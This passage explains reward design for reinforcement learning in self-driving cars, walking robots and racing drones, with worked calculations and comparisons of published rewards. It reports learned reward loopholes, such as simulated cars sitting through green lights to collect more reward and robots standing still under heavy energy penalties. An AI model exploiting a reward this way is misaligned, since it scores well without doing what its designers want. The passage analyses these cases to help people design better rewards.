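The calculation also doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash. Arriving safely scores highest in all four rows of the table, so even the town-driving reward favors avoiding collisions when possible. When Distelzweig and colleagues cut the fixed part of their crash penalty to a tenth of its value, the share of episodes with an at-fault collision rose only from 3.7% to 4.9%. The tolerated risk matters most when the car cannot drive safely, for example in thick fog, and should not set off.

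### Loopholes and warnings

To find a learnable loophole, a designer looks for a fault in the trained car's driving, then compares the trip's score with that of the same trip without the fault. If the worse trip scores higher, the reward caused the fault. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already found and removed them by trial and error.

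In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) found a flaw in a popular reward called Roach, which rewards the car at every step for matching a target speed. At a red light, that speed is zero. Lights in the simulator stay red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green light and collect more reward at the next red.

Their replacement pays only for the percentage of the route completed, so the total can never exceed 100. Faults such as speeding or harsh acceleration multiply that payment by a factor between 0 and 1, and a crash ends the episode. Whether this worked depended on the batch size, the number of experiences that the algorithm uses for each update. The figures are scores out of 100 on a simulated driving test:

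| Batch size | Roach reward | Route-completion reward |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 34 | 21 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 38 |

With the larger batches, the cars trained on Roach got stuck on many routes, where they kept collecting reward for good position and direction while stationary. The simpler reward gives a parked car nothing for these. Cars trained on it with 30 times as much data scored 64. A hand-programmed planner scored 73, but it had advance information about which hazards would appear.

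But the new reward fails the check on preferences. A car that crashes halfway along the route earns 50 points and loses 1, for a total of 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues kept the penalty small to avoid discouraging the car from driving early in training.

They also tried a reward that adds its terms in nuPlan's ratio of 5:5:4:2. It raised their nuPlan score by about 2.5 points, but the cars did worse in preliminary tests in the other simulator, because a parked car gets full marks for speed, comfort and time to collision. The reset distribution helped avoid this problem in nuPlan, where each episode starts with the car already moving at the human driver's recorded speed, so it could not simply stay parked.

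Two rewards from 2026 do score a crash below parking. In *Beyond Policy Support* (2026), a collision replaces the car's entire reward for a 3.2-second stretch with −5, so progress during that stretch cannot make up for it. Distelzweig and colleagues' simple reward gives 1 for reaching the goal and, for a crash, subtracts 0.5 plus 0.1 for every metre per second of speed. A crash at 10 metres per second therefore subtracts 1.5. By the same calculation as for the intersection, driving scores higher than parking unless the car crashes more than once every two trip lengths.

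The four warnings concern what designers leave out, count twice or fail to explain. A reward with no term for an outcome stays the same whether that outcome is good or bad, and Abouelazm and colleagues list nine papers that ignore comfort. Redundant terms count one outcome more than once, as when a reward penalizes both a collision and the repairs that follow.

Knox and colleagues received descriptions of the reward design process for eight papers. In all eight cases, the designers had tuned the reward by trial and error until the car drove satisfactorily. A reward tuned this way may suit only the algorithm and training length the designer happened to use. Knox and colleagues knew of no research into the consequences of such tuning, though some of them later took part in a laboratory study of the practice. They accept tuning when it adjusts a separate shaping reward, or when watching the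 car teaches the designer something new about what people want.

Only one of the 10 papers described its task completely, including the discount factor, the length of a time step and the conditions that end an episode. Such details can change which behaviour scores highest. Isele and colleagues allowed 60 seconds instead of 20 at intersections where the car's view was blocked. With the longer limit and the other numbers unchanged, a car that stays parked loses 3 points instead of 1, and the tolerated distance per crash falls from about 110 metres to 47.

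Abouelazm and colleagues object that some of these checks are impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving. They propose that software that generates dangerous traffic situations could help with some of the checking. Comparing crashing with parking, at least, requires only the reward formula and a few assumptions about the trip.

### From objectives to weights

A designer whose reward passes the checks still has to decide which terms to include and how to weight them. Even progress is hard to define. If a taxi earns reward for the share of the route it covers, one that always stops halfway scores the same as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Knox and colleagues prefer the second. They suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms need no separate weights. The US Department of Transportation valued a statistical life at $11.6 million in 2020,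 which puts the cost of a one-in-a-million risk of death at $11.60.

Shi and Knox propose a more general process in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, published in August 2026. The designer begins by listing everything the car should do and asking why each item matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. For example, avoiding traffic and roadworks matters because it saves time, and driving smoothly matters because it keeps the passengers comfortable.

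Each fundamental objective then needs a measure, such as trip duration in seconds or a passenger's rating. Shi and Knox give peak acceleration or jerk (how abruptly acceleration changes) as an example for minimising collisions, but these can be misleading because an emergency stop that prevents a collision also produces high values of both.

Next, the designer removes redundant measurements. This requires a graph with an arrow from each variable to the variables it affects, and a cost for including each variable in the reward. The reward covers a variable if it includes that variable or covers all its direct causes. Suppose harsh acceleration affects passenger ratings and fuel use, and route length also affects fuel use. The costs are 2 for acceleration, 1 for route length, 6 for ratings and 3 for fuel use. A reward that has to cover ratings and fuel use can include both, at a cost of 9,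 or include acceleration and route length instead, at a cost of 3.

The lower-cost choice works because every path through the graph to ratings or fuel passes through acceleration or route length. Finding the set of variables that blocks every such path at the lowest total cost is a minimum-cut problem. The algorithm solves this by treating the graph as a network of pipes, with each variable's cost as the capacity of its pipe. The largest flow from the root causes to the required outcomes equals the total cost of the minimum cut, and standard methods find both quickly.

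Replacing passenger ratings with acceleration can undo some of the first step. Asking why led the designer to reward outcomes instead of ways of driving, but acceleration describes how the car is driven. If passengers mind some kinds of acceleration more than others, the acceleration reward no longer measures what they want.

The last step sets the weights. The algorithm generates two trips, and a person chooses the better one. Suppose the designer needs to know how many extra minutes of travel a passenger would accept to avoid one hard stop, and is sure that the answer lies between 0 and 16. The first choice is between a trip with a hard stop and a trip without one that takes 8 minutes longer. Each choice halves the range, so five choices narrow it to half a minute.

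With more terms, each answer rules out every combination of weights on one side of a plane, and the algorithm chooses the next question so that the plane passes through the centre of what remains. The number of questions is at most of order n log κ, where κ = nR/ε, n is the number of terms, R is the size of the initial region containing the weights, and ε is the acceptable error. For four terms, R = 1 and ε = 0.01, n log₂ κ is about 35, although the bound leaves out a constant factor.

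Shi and Knox report no experiments; they did not train a robot or ask people the questions. The bound comes from established optimisation methods, so the main doubt is whether real tasks meet the assumptions.

The process assumes that the reward is a weighted sum. Knox and colleagues warned in 2021 that this may be wrong for driving, where a trip might count as a success only if the car arrives without a collision. Shi and Knox answer that a designer can build such conditions into the variables, such as one that equals 1 only for a safe arrival. But the designer has to think of that variable beforehand, because the questions are only used to adjust weights.

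The process also assumes that the designer can work out what causes what. Shi and Knox note that trip time and collisions affect each other, but their graph cannot contain loops, so they keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions because trip time can be measured first. If the designer lists no other cause of collisions, a reward that includes trip time automatically covers collisions, and the algorithm drops the collision term to avoid the burden of including it.

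Finally, every answer has to be right. Suppose a passenger would accept at most 5 extra minutes to avoid a hard stop, but says by mistake that the stop is worse than 8 extra minutes. The range becomes 8 to 16, and truthful answers to later questions push the estimate towards 8. No contradiction appears, because no later question tests the values already ruled out. Mistakes seem most likely where the weights matter most, since few people could say reliably whether one crash is worse than a million late arrivals.

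## Walking robots and rewards with many terms

A driving reward mostly adds up things that people want from a journey. Rewards for walking robots are also weighted sums, but many of their terms describe how the robot should move its legs and body. The task is usually to follow a commanded speed and direction. A robot can do that by walking, hopping or scuttling with its belly near the floor, and some of these gaits look strange or wear out the motors, so designers keep adding terms. Rewards for humanoid robots often have 20 or more terms, according to *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025).

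### Nine terms for a four-legged robot

Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a four-legged robot called ANYmal to cross slopes, stairs and rough ground. With 4,096 simulated copies practising side by side, training took under 20 minutes, and the policy then worked on the real robot. Their reward has nine terms:

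| Quantity | Weight | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Match to commanded forward and sideways speed | 1 | Task |
| Match to commanded turning speed | 0.5 | Task |
| Vertical speed of the body, squared | −4 | Style |
| Rolling and pitching speed, squared | −0.05 | Style |
| Joint speeds and accelerations, squared | −0.001 | Hardware |
| Joint torques, squared | −0.00002 | Hardware |
| Rate of change of the target joint positions, squared | −0.25 | Hardware |
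| Number of collisions (for example, of the knees) | −0.001 | Hardware |
| Time each foot spends in the air, minus 0.5 seconds | 2 | Style |

The match to a command is exp(−error²/0.25), which is 1 for a perfect match and approaches 0 as the error grows. The program multiplies every weight by the length of a time step, so the weights are in points per second.

The terms have different units, so a term with a tiny weight can still matter. If each of the robot's 12 joints exerts 40 newton-metres, the torque term subtracts 12 × 40² × 0.00002 = 0.38 points a second. That is about a quarter of the 1.5 points the robot can get by following its commands perfectly.

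The purposes in the table overlap. Rudin and colleagues wanted the hardware penalties to make the motion look more natural as well as smoother. They added the air-time term to encourage longer steps, which they found more visually appealing. A foot that swings for 0.7 seconds contributes 2 × 0.2 = 0.4, and one that swings for 0.3 seconds contributes −0.4, so the designer has assumed that quick, short steps are worse.

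The penalty on vertical speed also favours some gaits over others. A body that rises or falls at 0.5 metres a second loses 4 × 0.5² = 1 point a second, as much as it can earn for matching its forward speed. A bouncing robot incurs this penalty on every stride. In a trot, diagonally opposite legs move together and the body can stay more level.

Rudin and colleagues point out that no reward term prescribes a gait, but their robot always ended up trotting. The vertical penalty may be one reason. The robot also often dragged a leg or held its body too high or too low until they tuned the reward weights. When they tried the method on Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot before it would walk.

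Humanoid rewards usually contain more detailed instructions. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ECO*, trained a humanoid 70 cm tall, called BRUCE, with 12 terms based on the software package *Humanoid-Gym* (2024). Five of them concern style:

| Term | What earns the reward | Designer's assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Body height | Keeping the body about 45 cm above the ground | One height suits every speed and surface |
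| Foot clearance | Lifting the swinging foot to within 1 cm of a 3 cm target | The ground is nearly flat |
| Contact pattern | Having each foot on the ground or in the air on schedule | Steps follow a set rhythm |
| Air time | Keeping a foot in the air for up to 0.5 seconds per step | Longer steps are better |
| Joint posture | Keeping the sideways and twisting joints near their default angles | The legs should point straight ahead |

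These assumptions are reasonable for a small robot walking across a floor, but Huang and colleagues note that stairs require a higher foot lift. In *GaitSpan*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that reward terms for stabilising walking may suppress jogging or running. A runner has both feet off the ground for part of each stride, which a walking schedule forbids. Designers still use such terms. For example, *Visible-Reachable Workspace for Perception-Aware Humanoid Design* (2026) uses rewards for posture and foot air time, and a penalty for incorrect foot clearance.

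### Style terms as potentials

A designer who wants to keep the style terms can reduce their effect on the final gait by turning them into potentials. Jeon and colleagues tested this on a simulated humanoid that learned to run at up to about 3.5 m/s. Their baseline reward encouraged the robot to match the commanded speeds and included general penalties, such as for high torques, abrupt actions and falls. They then added three style terms, which favoured an upright torso, a body height of 0.60 m, and symmetrical legs pointing straight ahead.

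They trained the robot ten times each with the baseline alone, with the style terms as direct rewards, and with the same terms in potential-based form. A direct term rewards the robot at every step for being near the target height, while a potential-based term depends only on changes in that distance. To compare the policies fairly, they scored them all on the baseline reward only.

The potential-based terms sped up learning only slightly and gave a slightly higher final score. Their results varied less from run to run, with a variance of 0.946, compared with 1.905 for direct terms and 2.025 for the baseline. All three versions learned to run within about 30 minutes of computer time.

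The baseline robots ran with their legs turned inward and often fell in fast turns. Jeon and colleagues think this stance made the robots more stable sideways early in training and then persisted. Both kinds of style term corrected it. Because potential-based terms don't change which policy is optimal, the stance probably came from a bias in the search.

The direct terms had a stronger effect on the final gait. Robots trained with them ran at an average body height of 0.596 m, almost exactly the designers' target of 0.60 m, while those trained with the potential-based terms averaged 0.639 m. The direct form is the right one if the owner needs the robot to stay at 0.60 m, perhaps to fit under something, because height then belongs in the task reward. If the target was only a guess, the potential-based form lets the robot depart from it.

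The largest difference appeared when Jeon and colleagues varied the weight of one style term at a time, from a tenth of its tuned value to ten times it. When a direct term had a large weight, the robot satisfied that term but ran worse. The upright-torso term hurt running the most, because a runner's torso naturally sways and leans into turns. The potential-based terms gave much more consistent results over the whole range.

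Jeon and colleagues found that the discount factor in the formula for these terms made learning unstable, so they set it to 1 there and kept 0.99 for the rest of training. This leaves an extra reward of 1 − 0.99 = 0.01 times the potential at every step, so strictly speaking the terms no longer have the guarantee of potential-based shaping.

With a weight of 2 on the direct height term and 1 on the potential-based one, that remainder was 0.01 at the target height, 200 times smaller than the direct reward. Even at ten times the tuned weight, it was only 0.1. This probably explains much of the tolerance for badly chosen weights. The experiment covered one robot in simulation, but the method is easy to try elsewhere because converting a direct term takes only a line of code.

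### Gaits from an energy penalty

Another approach is to drop the style terms and penalise energy use. The owner of a robot wants a long battery life anyway, and biologists have used energy saving to explain why horses change gait as they speed up. Fu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Energy Consumption Leads to the Emergence of Gaits in Legged Robots*, applied the idea to a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. Leaving out two small penalties for drifting sideways and turning, their reward at each step was:

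reward = 20 × target speed − 20 × |speed − target speed| − 0.04 × motor power

The robot learned a separate policy for each of three target speeds. It walked at 0.375 metres a second, trotted at 0.9, and bounced at 1.5, with all four feet landing at about the same time. It used the same gaits on real ground. When trained without the energy penalty, it tapped its feet very rapidly, which wastes energy and can burn out the motors.

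The energy penalty alone did not produce these gaits. When Fu and colleagues trained the robot on flat ground, all ten attempts led to tilted, unstable gaits. Training on slightly bumpy ground solved the problem and also made the robot lift its feet higher, so the terrain replaced the usual reward for foot clearance. They also moved their beliefs about posture from the reward to the rules for ending an episode. An episode ended if the body dropped below 28 cm, rolled more than 0.4 radians (23 degrees) or pitched more than 0.2 radians (11 degrees).

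The weight of 0.04 also matters, because a robot can save the most energy by not moving. A robot that stands still loses 20 points for every metre per second of target speed, which cancels the first term of the reward. The formula calculates power as torque times joint speed, so standing adds no energy penalty, although real motors use electricity to hold a position. The total reward for standing still is therefore 0.

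If the robot moves at the target speed v, its reward is 20v minus the energy penalty. Fu and colleagues reported that the robot used 30.7 units of energy per metre when walking, 41.2 when trotting and 90.7 when bouncing. If these units are joules, walking at 0.375 metres a second requires 30.7 × 0.375 = 11.5 watts. With a penalty weight of 0.04, the reward is then 20 × 0.375 − 0.04 × 11.5 = 7.0 per step. The table repeats the calculation for the other gaits and for two larger penalty weights, with the target set to the speed in each row.

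| Behaviour | Motor power | Weight 0.04 | Weight 0.3 | Weight 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk at 0.375 m/s | 11.5 W | 7.0 | 4.0 | −0.6 |
| Trot at 0.9 m/s | 37.1 W | 16.5 | 6.9 | −8.0 |
| Bounce at 1.5 m/s | 136 W | 24.6 | −10.8 | −65.2 |
| Stand still | 0 W | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At a weight of 0.3, standing still already scores higher than bouncing. Trotting at 0.9 metres a second instead of the commanded 1.5 scores higher still, at 30 − 20 × 0.6 − 0.3 × 37.1 = 6.9 points. As the weight rises, the reward first favours moving slower than commanded, and later favours not moving at all. Each metre per second of speed earns at most 20 points and requires at least 30.7 watts, so standing still scores higher than all three gaits once the weight exceeds 20 / 30.7 = 0.65. A retrained robot might find gaits that use less power, which would raise this threshold somewhat.

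Liang, Sun and colleagues (2024) observed such a failure in *Adaptive Energy Regularization for Autonomous Gait Transition and Energy-Efficient Quadruped Locomotion*. They trained a single policy for all speeds and divided power by speed so that one weight could work for both fast and slow commands. With no energy term, their robot bounced at every speed. With a weight of 1, it walked at low speeds, trotted from about 1.1 metres a second, and from about 1.7 briefly had all four feet off the ground during the trot. With a weight of 1.5, it stopped moving when commanded to go faster than 1.9 metres a second. Their formula differs from that of Fu and colleagues, but here too the robot failed first at the fastest commands.

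The robots in the two experiments also moved differently at the same speed: at 1.5 metres a second, one bounced and the other trotted. An energy penalty produces a gait that suits the particular robot, formula and training ground, so a designer cannot count on getting the gait of a horse. Liang and colleagues also kept penalties for collisions, abrupt actions and a tilted trunk, because the energy penalty alone was not enough.

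### Limits in place of penalties

Many hardware terms stand in for limits. A motor that can safely exert 10 newton-metres can also safely exert 5, but a torque penalty reduces the reward even at 5. Constrained reinforcement learning lets the designer state the limit directly. Training then searches for the behaviour that earns the most reward while staying within the limit.

*Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023) used this approach on several legged robots of different shapes and sizes, and the designers had to tune only one reward coefficient. *CaT* (2024) uses a simpler mechanism. When the robot breaks a limit, the episode may end at random, so the robot risks losing its future rewards. A four-legged robot trained this way climbed stairs, a steep slope and a high platform. *CaT* still included "style constraints" to make the motion look natural.

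Huang and colleagues set a limit on energy use for the robot BRUCE, which the designer chooses in joules. The penalty is the robot's energy use multiplied by a weight that the algorithm adjusts during training. The weight starts at zero, rises while the robot uses more than the limit, and falls when it uses less.

To choose the energy limit, they trained a robot with ordinary reinforcement learning and found that it used about 100 joules in a 24-second episode at 0.1 metres a second. They then tried limits of 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 joules. The 60-joule limit, an average of 2.5 watts, best balanced saving energy with staying upright. Ordinary energy penalties gave no satisfactory balance, because small weights saved little energy and large ones made the robot fall often.

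On the real robot, the motors used an average of 1.75 watts with the limit and 3.91 watts with an ordinary energy penalty, at nearly the same speed. A conventional controller that plans each movement with a model of the robot used 9.12 watts. The robot with the limit also walked with straighter knees and lighter steps, although the reward had no term for either.

The method still relied on the designers' assumptions about style. Huang and colleagues kept all 12 reward terms, including those for body height and foot timing, and added a second limit on how far the left and right sides could differ. Without this limit, the robot walked unnaturally. The symmetry limit makes sense for an undamaged robot on level ground, but less so for one with a damaged leg or a load on one side.

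They also tried turning three more reward terms into limits, on self-collision, foot speed on contact and foot clearance. With five limits, the robots fell sooner and never met the self-collision limit. Huang and colleagues suggest that a humanoid has fewer ways than a four-legged robot to satisfy many limits at once, because its area of support is small. *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) still describes constrained learning on real humanoids as an open challenge.

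A limit can also fail in the same way as a penalty. If the designer sets an energy limit below what walking requires, standing still may be the best behaviour that satisfies it.

### Copying recorded motion

A designer can also show the robot examples of good movement. *Adversarial Motion Priors Make Good Substitutes for Complex Reward Functions* (Escontrela, Peng and colleagues, 2022) used a few seconds of motion capture from a German Shepherd. A second neural network learns to distinguish the robot's movements from the recorded ones, and the robot earns a style reward when its movements resemble the recording. This reward replaced the handwritten style terms. A real four-legged robot trained this way moved efficiently and changed gait naturally.

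The style reward can make the remaining weights easier to choose. *T-GMP* (2026), which combines recorded motion with terrain information, reports that the policy became much less sensitive to those weights, and that one set needed little adjustment when reused in later training runs.

Companies also use recorded motion. *Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), from the robot maker Figure, describes rewarding a humanoid for following human walking trajectories, with heel strikes, toe-offs and swinging arms. Other reward terms cover speed, power use and resistance to pushes. Figure wants its robots to move more like people, so the human gait is partly a goal in itself.

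If a designer only wants the robot to get somewhere, a recording of a dog or a person brings in many extra assumptions. It contains a body height and a stepping rhythm that suit the dog's or person's body, even though the designer never wrote them down. Lin and colleagues warn that human motion may not fit a robot's proportions, motor limits or energy use, and that a policy trained on recordings may fail on commands or terrain that the recordings do not cover.

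The humanoid of Jeon and colleagues, for example, learned to walk heel-to-toe although its reward had no term for this. BRUCE did not, even under a tight energy limit, and its designers think this gait would take more effort with its hardware. Training the robots to copy a human would have imposed it on both.

Lin and colleagues avoid human recordings by starting from a policy that can already walk. They speed up and combine its movements and, at higher speeds, reward the robot for compressing and extending its legs like springs. The robot can then walk, jog and run with a single policy. They still assume that good running resembles a bouncing spring and that it can be developed from the robot's existing walk.

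### Shorter lists for faster training

Some recent designers use fewer reward terms. Seo and colleagues used fewer than ten and added a term only if it was needed for training. Two humanoid models learned to walk in 15 minutes on a single graphics processor, despite rough ground and random pushes. The policies also worked on real robots. The penalties started small and grew as the robots stayed upright for longer, so they interfered less with early exploration.

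Much of the short list still concerns style. It sets a target height for the feet and penalizes leaving the default pose, crossing the feet, not keeping them parallel, and leaning the torso. Training also encourages a symmetrical gait by adding a mirror image of the robot's experience. The list has fewer weights to tune, but a designer who wants the robot to crouch or sidestep with crossed feet would have to change it.

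*STRIDE* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) changes the task term itself. Most walking rewards compare the robot's speed with the commanded speed, but onboard sensors cannot measure the robot's speed directly. The usual formula can also reward standing still. In Rudin and colleagues' version, a robot commanded to move at 0.25 metres a second earns exp(−0.25²/0.25) = 0.78 of the full speed reward without moving.

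Bohlinger and Peters reward acceleration, which an onboard sensor can measure. If a is the robot's acceleration and g is the acceleration it should have, both smoothed over time, the reward is:

r = a(2g − a) / 0.75²

If g is 0.5 metres per second squared, a robot that stands still has a = 0 and earns 0. At a = 0.5 it earns the maximum of 0.44, and at a = 1 it overshoots and earns 0 again. A second term rewards the robot for holding its speed once it has accelerated. That term measures the error relative to the commanded speed, so standing still soon earns only about 2% of it, however low that speed is.

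In simulation, two humanoid models learned to walk with 12 to 14 minutes of experience and about 440 falls each. Bohlinger and Peters also tested a built-in generator of alternating foot movements, which brought no gain. They still used reward terms for an upright trunk and a normal upper-body pose, and, like Seo and colleagues, they used mirrored experience. Removing the mirroring raised the training time from 13 minutes to 21 on one robot and 18 on the other, although they ran each version only twice.

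Bohlinger and Peters have not yet tried the reward on a physical robot, where sensor errors would build up. The robot estimates its speed by adding up its accelerations. If the sensor reads 0.02 metres per second squared too high, the estimate is 0.24 metres a second too high after a 12-second episode. That is almost half the commanded speed of 0.5 metres a second, so the robot could earn the full reward for holding the commanded speed while moving at about half of it.

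Commanding a robot's speed also specifies how it should travel. *A Balanced Data Diet* (2026) instead gives a four-legged robot a place to reach. The reward consists of a single term for success at the end of the episode, plus small penalties specific to the robot. One policy learned to cross 13 kinds of terrain, including stairs, balance beams and floating islands, with an average success rate of 73%.

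This took about a million simulated robots and 36 hours on at least 32 graphics processors. It also depended on the training program concentrating on situations where the robot succeeded some of the time. An existing method for choosing situations reached only 54%. The designers no longer had to describe a good step, but still had to choose the terrains, starting poses and goals.

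## Racing drones rewarded for winning instead of for progress

In a drone race, pilots fly small four-rotor aircraft through gates in a fixed order, and the first to complete a set number of laps wins. A computer can easily check who won, but researchers who trained drones to race usually rewarded them for getting closer to the next gate. In December 2025, three researchers dropped that reward and gave most of the points for reaching each gate, with more for reaching it before an opponent.

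### Progress towards the next gate

The progress reward came from car-racing games, where progress along the centre line of the track had worked well as a substitute for the true racing reward. A drone course has no centre line, so *Autonomous Drone Racing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) joined the centres of the gates with straight lines and rewarded progress along them. Later versions measure only the distance d from the drone to the centre of the next gate:

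progress reward = d before the step − d after the step

When the drone passes a gate, the following gate becomes the target.

In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*, Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2023) used this reward to train a drone called Swift, which won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. The reward also encouraged smooth commands and pointing the camera at the next gate, and subtracted 5 points for a crash. Training episodes started at randomly chosen gates, so the drone could practise every part of the track before it could fly a full lap.

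Swift lost four races by colliding with its opponent, four by hitting a gate and two by being slower. It had no information about the other drone. Kaufmann and colleagues noted that Swift always flew to minimize its expected finishing time, which may be too risky when leading and too cautious when trailing.

Autonomous drones have improved since then. *SkyDreamer* (Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues, 2025) mentions a neural controller that beat human world champions at a 2025 championship. *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that an autonomous drone beat three former world champions in October 2026.

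### Why progress is not quite a potential

The progress reward resembles potential-based shaping, an extra reward that cannot change which policy is optimal. If the potential is −d, the shaping reward is d before the step minus γ times d after it. The racing formula leaves out γ, which is the same as also subtracting (1 − γ) times d after each step.

This subtraction can be large. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2026) uses γ = 0.985 with 50 decisions a second. At 10 m from the gate, the subtraction is 0.15 points per step. A drone flying straight at the gate at 15 metres a second earns 0.3 points per step. The shaping formula would give it 0.45, so leaving out γ reduces its reward by a third.

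But the missing γ also rewards the drone for flying fast. A true potential-based term gives the same discounted total at any speed, so the designer has to add a separate reward for speed. With the racing formula, a stretch of track is worth a fixed number of points, and discounting makes those points worth more if they arrive sooner. At γ = 0.985, a point that arrives one second later is worth 0.47 points. Verraest and colleagues write that any path to the next gate earns the same total, but this is true only without discounting. With their γ of 0.997 and 90 decisions a second, each second of delay reduces a reward by 24%.

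The racing reward also departs from the shaping formula when the target changes. As the drone passes a gate, the distance to its target jumps from nearly 0 to perhaps 10 m. A potential of −d would fall by 10, and the shaping formula would subtract those points. The racing formula measures both distances to the same gate, so it subtracts nothing. On the track that Geles and colleagues use, the straight lines between the seven gates add up to about 66 m, so a drone earns about 66 points per lap. Like the simulated bicycle, the drone earns points by going in circles, but flying laps is its task.

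A designer could remove the jump by using the whole distance left in the race as the potential. The reward would then need another term to favour a fast finish. In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) give 10 points for finishing and nearly 200 for progress over three laps of the same track. Progress therefore makes up most of the task reward, leaving little other reward whose optimal policy the theorem about potentials could preserve.

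Researchers disagree about how much the progress reward prescribes. Song and colleagues call it a "task-level objective". They compared it with a reward for following a precomputed fastest path, using the same learning algorithm for both. In a more realistic simulator, the drone trained to follow the path failed, while the one trained on progress still passed every gate. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, consider the progress reward too prescriptive. Both views are reasonable, since a progress reward leaves the drone freer than a planned path does but still favours flying straight at the gate.

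Designers can build in further assumptions, such as where the camera should point. For drones that steer by camera, *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) reduces the points for progress when the camera is badly aligned with the gate, but still subtracts the full amount when the drone moves away. The full rate is 0.8 points per metre, so if poor alignment halves the gain, a drone that moves 1 m closer and then back loses 0.4 points. This prevents the bicycle's problem but penalises detours more heavily. The drone may not need this help, since the one trained by Verraest and colleagues learned to look towards the gates without any reward for it.

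### A reward for getting there first

Pasumarti and colleagues replaced the progress term with these rewards and penalties:

| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Passing a gate while ahead | 10 |
| Passing a gate while behind | 5 |
| Completing a lap while ahead | 50 |
| Crash that ends the attempt | −2 |
| Each time step in contact with something | −0.1 |
| Commanded turning rates | −0.15 × (roll² + pitch²) − 0.05 × yaw² |

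Roll, pitch and yaw are the drone's rotations about its three axes. The last row is a regularisation term, which discourages violent turning.

They trained drones on two tracks. The simpler one is a 5 by 5 m figure of eight with five gates, one of which the drone crosses twice per lap. The harder one measures 8 by 7 m and has six gates, two of which form a split-S, where the drone flies through one gate and then loops down and back through the other. A lap of either track has six gate passes, so a drone that leads throughout earns 6 × 10 + 50 = 110 points per lap before penalties, and one that trails throughout earns 30.

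Each track also has a version with obstacles, two on the simpler track and four on the harder one. The obstacles force the drone to move away from the next gate before reaching it. The drones received their own position but not the obstacles' positions, so they had to learn where the obstacles were during training.

Pasumarti and colleagues compared four ways of training:

| Reward | Alone | Against an opponent |
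|---|---|---|
| Dense | Progress towards the next gate | Progress, plus a reward for gaining ground on the opponent |
| Sparse | Gates and laps | Gates and laps, with more points for being ahead |

Two drones, each with its own neural network, learned at the same time under the competitive sparse reward. Each received the other's position and velocity. The training ran 10,240 simulations in parallel, according to *Mastering the Art of the Game*, an article from the American supercomputing centre NCSA.

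### Flying alone, with and without obstacles

The researchers first tested the drones that had trained alone, giving each 50 runs of three laps in simulation:

| Track | Dense: average lap | Dense: success | Sparse: average lap | Sparse: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpler | 4.76 s | 100% | 5.29 s | 100% |
| Simpler, with obstacles | None completed | 0% | 5.72 s | 98% |
| Harder | 5.68 s | 98% | 6.42 s | 94% |
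| Harder, with obstacles | None completed | 0% | 10.08 s | 0% |

Without obstacles, the dense reward was better. Laps with the sparse reward took 11% longer on the simpler track and 13% longer on the harder one. A drone flying alone has no opponent to beat, so it probably gets the same points for a slow lap as for a fast one, apart from discounting.

When the track had obstacles, drones trained on the dense reward never completed a lap. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute this to the progress term, which they say discouraged any move away from the gate. These drones collided 175 times in 50 runs on the simpler track but never on the harder one, perhaps because they stopped before reaching an obstacle.

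This looks like a bias in the search. Suppose a drone is hovering 3 m from a gate with an obstacle in the way. To get round it, the drone has to move out to 4 m from the gate over half a second, then cover those 4 m in one second. With γ = 0.985 and 50 decisions a second, as in Geles and colleagues, it loses 0.84 points on the way out and gains 1.94 on the way in. Staying put earns nothing, so the detour scores higher, as it would for any γ above about 0.96. But a drone that makes only small changes to its flight loses reward as soon as it backs away. The simulated arm that got stuck against the outside of the socket had the same problem.

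The progress reward can work even when the drone has to take a detour. In a split-S, the drone also has to move away from the lower gate before it can turn back, yet the progress reward still reached 98% on the harder track. Momentum may help, because it carries the drone past the upper gate anyway.

The experiment tested only straight-line progress. As with the peg, measuring progress along a route around the obstacles would reward the detour from the start, but Pasumarti and colleagues point out that a planned route would fail if the obstacles moved.

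### What an opponent adds

They then raced the four kinds of drone against each other in simulation, 50 times per pairing on each version of the tracks. The drone trained with the sparse competitive reward won 91.17% of its races on average. Without obstacles, it beat the drone trained alone on progress in all 50 races on the simpler track and in 42 of 50 on the harder one. But on the simpler track, it won only 62% of races against the drone trained alone on the sparse reward, and 66% against the one trained on progress with an opponent. Pasumarti and colleagues attribute many of these failures to opponents that flew erratically or crashed into the sparse-reward competitive drone.

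The average may overstate how well the drone races. It covers 12 pairings, and in five of them the opponent came from a training method that had failed on that track, so the drone only had to finish to win. But finishing was difficult on the harder track with obstacles. The four win rates above and the average of 91.17% imply that the drone won at least 82% of its races in each of the other pairings, including those on that track. The drone trained alone on the sparse reward never completed the three laps needed to win there.

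The opponent therefore helped with more than speed, but the experiment does not show how. Part of the advantage may come from selection, because the researchers trained two competing drones and kept the one with the higher total reward.

An opponent can turn an all-or-nothing reward into a graded one. Suppose two drones have the same average lap time, and each drone's times vary with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Each has a 50% chance of the 50-point lap bonus, so its expected bonus is 25 points. If one drone gets faster, its expected bonus rises:

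| Average advantage | Chance of finishing the lap first | Expected bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50% | 25 |
| 0.05 s | 64% | 32 |
| 0.1 s | 76% | 38 |
| 0.5 s | Nearly 100% | 50 |

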